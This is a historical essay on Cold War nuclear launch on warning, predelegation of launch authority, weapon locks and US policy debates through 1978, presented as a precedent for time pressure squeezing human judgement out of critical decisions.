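# Launch on warning as a Cold War precedent for speed pressure on human decisions

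## Missile flight times and the minutes left to decide

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles because sensors report an incoming attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. The United States and the Soviet Union both took up the idea during the Cold War, after ballistic missiles had cut the time a nuclear attack took to arrive from hours to minutes. Leaders who waited for certainty could lose the weapons they needed to retaliate, but launching without it could start a nuclear war over a faulty sensor. Governments still keep much of the record secret, and nearly all the public minute-by-minute figures come from American documents.

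### From bombers to missiles

In the 1950s the main threat to the United States and the Soviet Union came from bombers, which needed hours to reach their targets. By 1960 the United States had almost finished a chain of radars along the northern edge of the continent, and National Security Council planners expected it to leave "adequate time" for a decision. American bombers could also take off before anyone had decided on war. Under a procedure called positive control, which President Eisenhower approved in 1958, they would fly to holding points near Soviet territory and circle there until they were ordered to attack or, if the warning proved false, to go home.

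Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning* that missiles could not be recalled after launch. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from close to the American coast could arrive in 10 to 12 minutes.

By the 1970s most American land-based missiles were Minutemen, kept in hardened underground launchers called silos. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, counted 1,000 Minutemen and 54 older Titans at nine sites. A silo could withstand a near miss, but it could not move and the Soviet Union knew where each one was, so its safety depended on Soviet missiles being inaccurate. *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study by the aerospace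 company McDonnell Douglas for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that a determined Soviet effort to improve accuracy and put several warheads on each of its largest missiles could allow a first strike to destroy 85 per cent of the Minuteman silos by 1976. This worst-case forecast assumed that the Minutemen stayed in their silos.

### Three ways to respond

Planners distinguished strategic warning, which consists of signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as the dispersal of its forces, from tactical warning, which is sensor information that an attack has already been launched. How a state chooses to respond to tactical warning depends heavily on its second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Submarines hidden at sea provide this capability best.

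Suppose a satellite detects several hundred missiles rising from Soviet silos. A president who launches on warning gives the order based on that report, and the American missiles leave while the Soviet ones are still climbing over the Arctic. A president who launches under attack waits for officers to check the report against other sensors and judge the size and target of the attack, then fires before the first warhead lands. A president who rides out the attack waits until warheads have exploded on American soil, then retaliates with the remaining forces, chiefly submarines at sea and any bombers that got into the air.

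Launch on warning and launch under attack differ only slightly, and American officials did not always distinguish them in the same way. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Burr notes that others used "launch under attack" only for a launch ordered after an actual detonation. The Joint Chiefs' dictionary adopted the wider sense, "prior to first impact". The Soviet posture of the 1980s, launch from under attack, called for launching only after the first detonations.

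Besides risking the loss of silos, ride-out assumes that somebody survives to give the order. A decapitating strike is meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed for retaliation, so a country could keep plenty of working weapons and still be unable to use them. Washington, near the Atlantic, was an easy target for a submarine.

### The sensors

The first American sensors built to detect missiles were the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Thule began operating in September 1960 and Fylingdales, the last, in January 1964. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history, puts the radars' range at about 3,000 miles and their warning time at close to 15 minutes. The radars also gave a rough count of the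 warheads and the approximate time and area of impact. They could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so about half of the flight was over before the warning came.

In November 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the early Atlas missiles. Burr doubts that this was feasible. The first American ICBMs burned liquid fuel and took up to 15 minutes to prepare, as long as the warning itself. The solid-fuelled Minuteman, which entered service in late 1962, removed that delay. The secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first 20, once on normal alert, could all be launched within 30 seconds.

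Satellites then lengthened the warning. The first operational satellite of the Defense Support Program, launched in 1971, carried an infrared sensor that could detect the hot exhaust of a missile as it rose from its launcher. Wainstein and colleagues credited the system with extending warning of an ICBM attack from 15 minutes to perhaps 27, and McDonnell Douglas wrote of "nearly 30" minutes. The satellites were also expected to provide better information. Exercises with the older sensors had shown that leaders would know little more than that a fairly large number of warheads was coming, with a rough idea of where and when.

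### One attack, minute by minute

McDonnell Douglas divided the response into four intervals: the flight of the attacking missiles, the delay before warning, the time for a decision, and the time to send the order and get the missiles clear. Its figures, based on how it expected the satellites to work by 1973, can be used to trace a single Soviet ICBM attack on the Minuteman fields.

At minute 0 the Soviet missiles leave their silos. Within two minutes a satellite warning reaches the air defence headquarters, NORAD, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there have to decide whether the signal is real. McDonnell Douglas expected them to have reliable warning by minute 6 at the latest, helped by a separate system that detected missiles by how they disturbed radio signals.

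The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes the human steps in a launch decision. An emergency conference connects the president with senior nuclear advisers, who brief him on the options and their consequences. After he chooses, officers authenticate his decision, then format and transmit the order.

With impact at minute 30, the president must decide by minute 12 whether to launch, because the steps after the decision take up to 18 minutes. The command centre needs four minutes to prepare and send the order, launch crews need 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it, and a rising Minuteman needs up to three minutes to get clear of explosions near its base. If the assessment ended at minute 6, six minutes remain for the conference, the briefing and the decision. Warning from the big radars, which would have confirmed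 the satellite's report, arrives between minutes 12 and 15, after the president's deadline.

Even this case is optimistic because it leaves out submarines, whose missiles would have reached the Minuteman fields first. McDonnell Douglas concluded that, because of those missiles, the Minutemen could not get away in time.

The 11 minutes for the crews, the largest item in the count, were partly a deliberate safeguard. Fifty missiles shared five launch control centres, and any centre could cancel a launch command issued by another. A crew that had not finished checking the order had to cancel, so the Air Force set the interval to suit the slowest crew. It had once allowed six minutes, but some crews could not meet that standard. A common start time also kept American warheads from destroying one another over their targets.

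Other estimates of the launch time are much shorter. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of launch on warning, told the National Security Archive that McDonnell Douglas was mistaken and that launching took three minutes at most; the 11-minute rule may have dated from the late 1960s. The RAND study of 1975 gave about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. Unlike Blair's figure, RAND's includes the climb. Adding three minutes for the climb to Blair's figure gives at most six minutes, close to RAND's estimate.

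| Estimate | Decision to safe altitude | Latest minute for a decision, if impact is at minute 30 |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas, 1971 | 18 minutes | 12 |
| RAND, 1975, quoted by the National Security Archive | about 7 minutes | 23 |
| Blair, quoted by the National Security Archive, plus 3 minutes' climb | about 6 minutes | 24 |

Blair's three minutes may cover only the crews' part of the work. If so, transmission adds another four minutes, and the last moment for a decision is about minute 20. Blair had served on a launch crew, and RAND's figure also supports a shorter time, so the shorter estimates are the better guide to the Minuteman force of the mid-1970s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, gives an even shorter launch process of two minutes for American ICBMs, compared with 12 for missiles on submarines.

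### The president's share

The shorter estimates would leave a president well over ten minutes, but the usual figures are lower. Burr writes that President Carter would have had about three to seven minutes during a 1980 false alarm that appeared to show 2,200 Soviet ICBMs on their way. Blair put the maximum at ten minutes, according to a 2017 article in The Japan Times. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, because establishing that the attack is real takes up so much of the half hour. No president has ever had to make this decision during an actual attack, so all of these figures are estimates, and they depend mostly on assumptions about how long the assessment and the conference would last. McDonnell Douglas declined to put even upper and lower bounds on the time leaders would take. It thought that in a surprise attack, merely assembling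 them and finding out who was in charge could take hours.

According to a handbook that the Joint Chiefs prepared for the president, he would have to decide whether to strike only nuclear targets, other military targets too, or cities and industry as well. He would also have to decide which Communist countries to attack and whether to spare the government centres in Moscow and Peking. McDonnell Douglas thought it unlikely that a president would know these options well, and expected him to want advice before using any of them.

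A 1961 Pentagon review of a new control system for the bomber and missile force found that having to "race enemy missiles" was unacceptable as national policy because it forced leaders into a snap decision between an all-out response and none. A 1978 Defense Department study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, as saying that the system is "not designed to debate the decision."

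### The speed-pressure claim

One can infer from this history that when waiting means losing one's weapons, competition in speed pushes human judgement out of the decision. An opponent's faster or more accurate missiles set a deadline, after which an order to fire is worth much less. Each side responds with faster sensors, launchers and communications. Once engineers have made these as fast as they can, the remaining delay is the time people take to understand what is happening and decide, so the pressure shifts to shortening that time.

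Short warning times can push leaders toward three responses. They can authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. They can automate the decision by connecting sensors to the launch order. Or they can keep the decision themselves but make it too quickly to deliberate, so that a president formally chooses but in practice approves what the warning system and the briefing officer present.

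These figures complicate the claim, because faster machinery can give people more time to decide. Satellites added about 12 minutes of warning, and if RAND's estimate of launch times was right and McDonnell Douglas's was wrong, the president gained another 11. But the same improvements also made launch on warning possible. With radar warning alone and 18 minutes needed to launch the missiles and get them clear, the president would have had no decision to make, because the missiles could not have escaped before the warheads landed.

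The claim also assumes that waiting means losing the weapons. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress that a president may always decline to fire, and that the decision becomes less urgent as more of a country's forces can survive an attack. They still recommended keeping the ability to fire promptly, to support deterrence. A state with missiles in silos and submarines at sea would lose only part of its force by waiting. Whether its leaders feel they must hurry depends on how much they value that part and whether they trust their communications to survive.

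## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the locks that followed

In the 1950s the United States had no dependable way to get an order from the president to its nuclear forces during an attack. A Soviet strike on Washington could have left commanders elsewhere with working weapons and nobody to tell them whether to use them. President Eisenhower therefore gave senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a policy called predelegation. It stayed secret until the early 1980s.

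Advance permission broke with a recent rule. In 1948 President Truman's National Security Council had reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president. Truman also kept the weapons in civilian hands. They had no locks, and he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Eisenhower moved most of the weapons to the Defense Department (Burr, 2025), so the armed forces had both the weapons and advance permission to use them.

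### What Eisenhower approved

Eisenhower started with air defence. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he suggested that an officer whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would surely use every weapon at hand. In April he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. This permission resembled launch on warning because an officer could act on radar evidence before any bomb had fallen, but his weapons would hit the incoming aircraft, not the Soviet Union. Eisenhower considered advance authority over military targets at some distance from civilians "a very much less serious matter", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

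A broader authorisation followed in May 1957. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written the next year by James Lay, the council's executive secretary, the authorisation added attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them, which took until 1959. The recipients included the commanders-in-chief in Europe and the Atlantic and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles.

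The order to the commander of the Strategic Air Command appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. He could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor, and his authority lapsed once he could reach either of them. The attack had to be a major assault that threatened the country or large American forces. It had to be nuclear only if he was retaliating for an attack on the United States itself. Burr (2001) notes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that the commander in Europe could have answered an overwhelming conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

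McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules in September 1964. They were essentially still Eisenhower's.

| Situation | Duty to consult the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | None | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not automatically Soviet territory |
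| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | Soviet territory |

Retaliation also required proof that a nuclear attack had taken place. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know this "in fact". The Atlantic commander's instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, show how hard that was to put into practice. He could assume an attack on the United States only after he had tried every available means of communication and established that communication was impossible. Lost contact could therefore serve as evidence of an attack, although communications can fail for other reasons. Much of the text is still secret, so other checks may have applied. He also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, which gave a last chance to correct a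 mistake. Missiles did not offer that chance.

### Insurance and its risks

Predelegation was meant to guard against a decapitating strike. In May 1957 the State Department officials Smith and Bowie, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut the commander off from the president. The arrangement made sense as insurance, but it gave no reason for restraint to a Soviet leader who did not know about it.

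Dulles worried about the effect on diplomacy. He pointed out that keeping the decision with the president was a political advantage. He also expected the instructions to leak, after which allies might restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or even try to expel American forces. In response, Eisenhower limited access to six or seven top commanders, who would have to certify that they had shown the instructions to nobody else. He accepted one substantive limit, that commanders defending forces abroad must respect agreements with the host country.

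Eisenhower worried more about recklessness and error. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and over the next year he tightened the wording so that no one could assume authority "through accident or misinformation". Lay found that even a careful officer following the draft could widen a war. The draft treated one submarine trying to enter a major American port as an attack. It let commanders presume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese, although Lay thought a Middle Eastern country might be responsible. It also let them strike all parts of the attacking force, including those inside Soviet territory, and he warned that with long-range weapons such a defence could amount to retaliation.

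Burr thinks Eisenhower accepted these risks because he trusted his commanders and did not believe the Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction. But in January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that an officer who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the White House might begin a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack.

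### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

The practice continued after both warnings. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In March 1964 McNamara himself recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, and Johnson did, describing it as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. That autumn, after his election opponent Barry Goldwater raised the subject, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed and did not correct the record when Bundy advised him to make a statement.

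The 1964 instructions, code-named Furtherance, required confirmation that nuclear weapons had exploded on American territory, according to the National Security Archive (2018). A commander who had that confirmation and could not reach the president or a successor could attack every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia. Fallout from strikes on its neighbours would probably have reached Yugoslavia anyway. The main war plan let the president leave China out of the attack, but the emergency instructions did not give commanders that choice.

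Johnson changed this in October 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the meeting at which Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed that commanders strike only the country responsible, answer a small or accidental attack with a limited response, and meet a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old rule, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. Commanders kept their authority but no longer had to choose between an all-out nuclear response and none.

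Less is known about how far down the chain of command this authority went. Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation let it go no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, who were one step below the commanders-in-chief. In December 1958 he resisted letting even officers at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, receive authority without his specific approval. The 1968 instructions included arrangements for four of the commanders-in-chief to pass on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable. Burr could not establish whether President Nixon changed Johnson's rules, and in 1978 the Pentagon was still uneasy about how a president's authority would pass to someone else during an attack.

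Blair's research, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. According to Knight-Boyle, what appears to have been the last formal authority ended in 1992. It allowed the head of NORAD to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led the command responsible for American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

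### Locks on the weapons

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019), a comparison of launch procedures in the nuclear-armed states, distinguishes legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry one out. Before the 1960s, nobody needed permission to make an American bomb work. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

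Kennedy's immediate concern was the weapons stationed with NATO allies. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" individual might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending more weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued that June, ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American units. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained the technology in an attached memorandum.

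Longer-range missile warheads and most aircraft bombs would receive an electromechanical lock that needed a preset numerical code. Bombs that could not easily take this device would have a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Arming plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner put the cost of the programme at about $23 million and expected installation to finish in August 1964. He thought the locks would stop a disturbed individual and deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis. An organised group or foreign power that captured a weapon might still get round the lock unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

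Wiesner did not expect the lock hardware to make the weapons less reliable, but they would be useless if the code never arrived. If a distant headquarters held the code, a strike on that headquarters could leave the weapons locked, which was the danger that predelegation guarded against. Giving the code to the American officer guarding the weapon kept it as ready to fire as before, but the lock then gave little protection against that officer.

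The armed forces long accepted the risk of an unauthorized launch from submarines. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine missiles, crews had the technical ability to launch them even when cut off from national leaders. Bruce Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command also kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years, so that a lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied that crews ever enabled a Minuteman with such a code, and the claim remains disputed.

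### Two people and a valid order

The two-person rule guards against a rogue insider by requiring two people to act at critical steps. Lewis and Tertrais use the term for several arrangements, including two officers who must act at the same moment and an official whose only job is to verify an order. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers turn their keys together. The rule adds little time, but one dead or unwilling officer can stop a crew. The Air Force allows for this by not requiring every crew to act. Knight-Boyle writes that launch commands from any two of a squadron's five crews are enough, even if the other six officers refuse. On a submarine, four officers reportedly must take part, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives.

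Crews also need proof that an order is genuine. The president carries a card, known as the biscuit, with a code that identifies him to the Pentagon's command centre but does not unlock any weapons. Officers there check the code, then send an encrypted message of about 150 characters that contains the war plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from a safe. Knight-Boyle estimates that the command centre could send the message within a minute of the president's order. Checking the message was one of the tasks in the 11 minutes that McDonnell Douglas allowed Minuteman crews.

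The president can also lose access to the biscuit. Jimmy Carter reportedly sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit, and Bill Clinton is said to have lost his for months. Hospital staff separated Ronald Reagan from his card after the attempt on his life in 1981. Even when the check works, it establishes only that the president gave the order, and no second person has to agree with it.

### The satchel

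The emergency satchel, later called the football, addressed the same problem as predelegation. An officer who stays near the president carries what the president needs to give an order, so commanders are less likely to have to act alone. Edward Beach, a naval aide to Eisenhower, devised it, and aides were carrying a locked satchel by 1957. At first it held emergency proclamations and documents authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Burr traces its shift towards rapid launch to early 1962, when Kennedy asked what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to order an immediate strike. The Joint Chiefs later added a handbook of attack options, with cartoons and colour schemes to make it easier to follow.

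Carter still found the war plans too dense for a quick decision, and officials reduced them to a simpler list. The satchel now weighs about 45 pounds and reportedly holds communications equipment. It is useful only if it stays with the president. When Kennedy was shot in 1963, the officer carrying it was at the back of the motorcade. In 1981, the aide carrying it was left at the hotel when Reagan's car rushed to the hospital.

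Britain still relies on instructions written in advance. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after a series of checks has convinced him that an attack has destroyed the British government. Its contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using his own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A prime minister can use the letter to forbid retaliation, whereas Eisenhower's instructions gave commanders permission to retaliate. Lewis and Tertrais do not list Britain among the countries known to use coded locks.

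### Authority passed to officers

American predelegation partly supports the speed-pressure claim. Speed mattered most in air defence, where a commander who waited for Washington might have lost the chance to shoot down a bomber. Advance permission to retaliate had more to do with broken communications. A commander who first had to establish that a nuclear attack had occurred could not have launched the silo-based missiles before they were hit.

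In both cases presidents passed the decision to officers, not machines. Burr calls the pre-1968 response to an attack while the president was missing "automatic". It left a commander little choice about the scale of the strike, but he still had to decide that the conditions were met and give the order. The Soviet Union's later backup launch system, Perimeter, similarly left the last step to officers in a reserve command post.

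The delegation was also reversible. Knight-Boyle attributes the return of authority to the president partly to better warning and communications, which made it less likely that commanders would be cut off. Aircraft can now take over if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, and one type can send launch commands to Minuteman missiles. Faster warning and communications made it easier for presidents to keep the decision, although they would still have only minutes to make it.

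## The American option to launch before impact

Predelegation was meant for commanders who could not reach the president. It did not help a president who was in contact with his commanders while Soviet missiles flew towards the Minuteman silos. For twenty years American officials argued over whether he should be able to fire the Minutemen before the warheads arrived. Air Force planners wanted that option, but many civilian officials thought it dangerous. It entered the war plan in October 1979 despite their objections.

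### Early doubts, 1959 to 1962

Officials were thinking about launch on warning before the first American ICBMs entered service. In May 1958 Robert Fearey of the State Department tried to work out when Washington could consult London before retaliating. One of his cases was an attack that sensors had detected but had not yet landed. According to the National Security Archive, he thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate.

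Jerome Wiesner, then a member of Eisenhower's science advisory committee, briefed the president on missile warning in June 1959. Burr treats the briefing as an early case for launch on warning, because Wiesner said that warning would give time to ready American missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". But *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age* (Wiesner 1959), the full text of the briefing, presents this need as temporary. Warning would at first give bombers time to take off, and later give crews time to prepare the early missiles, which were slow to launch. Once the country had protected or mobile missiles that could fire quickly, such as Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, warning would provide only "some decision time if that is in fact needed".

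Wiesner also wanted the decision to retaliate to rest on firmer evidence than radar. He urged the government to install a bomb-alarm system, which would report the first nuclear explosion on American soil. He expected Soviet warheads to arrive over half an hour or more, so a report of the first explosion would still leave time to save many of the remaining American weapons. His advice was therefore closer to firing after the first detonation than to launch on warning.

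Others were blunter about the risk of error. *U.S. Confidence In Attacking Strength*, a press report from May 1959, describes a speech to aviation writers by Vice-Admiral J. H. Sides, who ran the Pentagon's weapons evaluation group. Sides said that the possibility of a false alarm might force the United States to ignore its warning systems and absorb an attack before retaliating. In July 1960 the National Security Council's Planning Board doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch missiles, which could not be recalled, based on a warning system alone. Like Wiesner, the board wanted a reliable bomb alarm. Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, raised a different objection that summer. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted a missile force that could both react within two to five minutes of warning and survive an attack. Smith asked why a survivable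 force would need "instant reaction".

The best-known refusal came from Robert McNamara. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, argued that a proposed warning satellite called MIDAS would make launch on warning possible. A witness later recalled that McNamara was "furious". He reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. The story rests on one person's memory, and it is hard to reconcile with McNamara's assurance to a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to launch some missiles. But it is consistent with his refusal to deploy MIDAS in August 1962, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important.

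### Planners, launch crews and the arms talks

By 1968 officers at Strategic Air Command were worried about an attack they called pindown. Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields so that no missile could launch safely until Soviet ICBMs arrived to destroy the silos. According to excerpts from the command's history that the National Security Archive published in 2019, planners concluded that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" but judged it "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have reduced the president's control.

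The planners expected the political objections to fade as warning systems improved and the government adopted more "streamlined" procedures for its highest decision-makers. They also foresaw new safety rules and shorter checklists for launch crews. These expectations are some of the clearest evidence for the speed-pressure claim, because the planners treated the president's part in the decision as one of the delays to shorten.

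Bruce Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, when the satellites were coming into use and the formal option was still at least five years away.

The two superpowers discussed launch on warning in the spring of 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In April the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy's missiles struck. A few weeks later Gerard Smith, by then head of the American delegation, asked whether governments should plan to fire "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals", which he thought would be very dangerous. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, resented the question. He told an American general that a military man ought to know the answer, and later suggested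 that American military manuals assumed launch on warning.

Smith saw some advantage in leaving Moscow unsure, both as a deterrent and as a bargaining tool. But he decided that a "mistaken view" of American policy was the greater danger, so in May he quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. If Blair's account of crew training is right, Ogarkov's understanding of what American forces were preparing to do was more accurate than the impression Laird's statement gave.

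### The case for the capability

The deterrence argument took shape in 1971. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, set it out in January. In May, Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force who was on the SALT delegation, made a similar case to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Brown's version mattered more because he later became President Carter's defense secretary.

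The argument assumed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy the silos. Officials at a White House meeting in March 1971 agreed that this would happen, but the Defense Department expected it by the middle of the decade and the intelligence agencies expected it later. In 1975 Builder and his RAND colleagues thought the fear of such an attack was exaggerated, though they could find no good way to protect the silos. By 1978 Brown expected the American missiles to become vulnerable in the early 1980s.

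The next premise is that an attack on empty silos fails. The Soviet Union would use its most accurate weapons against silos whose missiles were already on their way to Soviet targets. It could not easily avoid this by changing the timing of its attack. A government advisory committee examined the problem in January 1971, assuming that Soviet submarines would attack the bomber bases and Soviet ICBMs the silos. If the Soviet Union launched all the missiles together, those from the submarines would land first and remove any doubt about the attack. If it timed them to land together, it would have to launch the ICBMs first, and satellites would detect them. Commander James Martin told the committee that the president would then have about 20 minutes in which he "might decide to launch on warning".

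From these premises Perez and Brown concluded that the ability to launch would be enough to deter an attack. Soviet planners would know that the Minutemen could be launched before impact, and they could never be sure that a president would not do so. Brown thought this would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Because the argument did not depend on a president intending to launch, its supporters could back the capability while opposing a policy of using it. Perez wrote that he was "not advocating" its adoption. Brown conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic" and wanted a launch only on "unambiguous" warning.

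The option was also attractive because it needed no new missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed launching on warning among the possible answers to ICBM vulnerability. The alternatives included moving missiles among many shelters, defending them with interceptors, and carrying a new missile, the MX, on aircraft or small submarines. All of these would have needed a lot of new hardware.

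The weak point in the deterrence argument is its assumption about what Soviet planners believed. If they had counted on blinding the satellites or pinning the missiles down, the option would have deterred very little. American officials had almost no evidence about Soviet thinking on this, and the argument is strongest if Soviet planners were cautious and expected American technology to perform well.

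### The case against it

Critics' first objection was that the United States could retaliate without its ICBMs because its submarines would survive. Builder and his colleagues favoured developing the technical ability to launch before impact as a deterrent, but they did not think saving the ICBMs was important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

Supporters could answer that in the 1970s ICBMs were much better than submarine missiles at destroying hardened targets, including Soviet silos and command bunkers. A president who lost the ICBMs could still have retaliated against cities but would have had less to use against Soviet forces. Whether that loss justified a decision in minutes depended on whether one thought a nuclear war could remain limited to military targets. Perez evidently thought it could, since he proposed answering an attack with 200 to 300 Minutemen aimed away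 from cities. The National Security Archive doubts that such a reply would have kept the war limited.

Launch on warning could also make a crisis worse. K. Wayne Smith, who assessed Brown's letter for Kissinger, warned it might encourage either side to act hastily. When each government knows the other may fire on a sensor report, an ambiguous signal becomes much more frightening to both. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and a hawk on Soviet policy, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Even so, he thought Washington could "be forced" into it if the Minutemen seemed vulnerable, and he listed only two alternatives, acquiring a first-strike capability and moving all the missiles to sea.

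Nearly every objection to launch on warning cited the chance of a mistake. In 1969, after opponents of missile defence in Congress had suggested launch on warning as another way to protect the silos, White House staff prepared Kissinger to call it "dangerous and irresponsible" because the existing sensors produced so many false reports. A decade later the physicist Richard Garwin was still defending launch under attack as a deterrent, while Fred Iklé, a former head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in the Washington Post that it could lead to accidental war.

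### The Pentagon's two studies of 1978

Under Carter, the Defense Department examined the option twice in one year. The first study, on modernising the ICBM force, went to Brown in June with a covering memorandum by Russell Murray, the assistant secretary for program analysis (Murray 1978, *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force*). The analysts apparently found that the United States already had an operational ability to launch on warning. They accepted the main argument for having one, that a credible capability might strengthen deterrence by creating "great uncertainty" in the minds of Soviet leaders.

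They then considered what relying on the tactic would require if deterrence failed. If the government lost contact with the president, it would need a way to pass authority within moments to a survivor who knew what to do. The president and every likely successor would have to know the attack-assessment systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. The analysts accepted that a president could act that quickly, but they thought it wrong for policy to require it. They concluded that launch under attack was not a workable substitute for a less vulnerable missile force.

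Two other findings from that year support the analysts' doubts about preparation. In January William Odom, a military officer on the National Security Council staff, listened to Carter's visit to the Pentagon command centre. He wrote in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (Odom, 1978) that the president "seems not to have been aware" of some weaknesses of the warning satellites. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that a president who was in Washington when an attack came could command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, "but not both".

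In October, Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon policy official, drew a distinction that became the basis of the eventual compromise. In a heavily censored paper that Burr has published, he considered it useful to remind Moscow that it could not count on finding the silos full, but he considered depending on a launch before impact unacceptable on military, technical, political and, he believed, moral grounds.

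In November, Brown (1978) sent Carter *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*, which gave the results of the second study. Leon Sloss had directed the study, which examined what American weapons should hit. It was as critical of launch under attack as Murray's. It concluded that the option would often "rule out a real choice by the President", that he should not face a "use or lose" decision while he had alternatives, and that relying on the option would raise the risk of accidental war. Sloss's team nevertheless recommended adding such an option to the plans.

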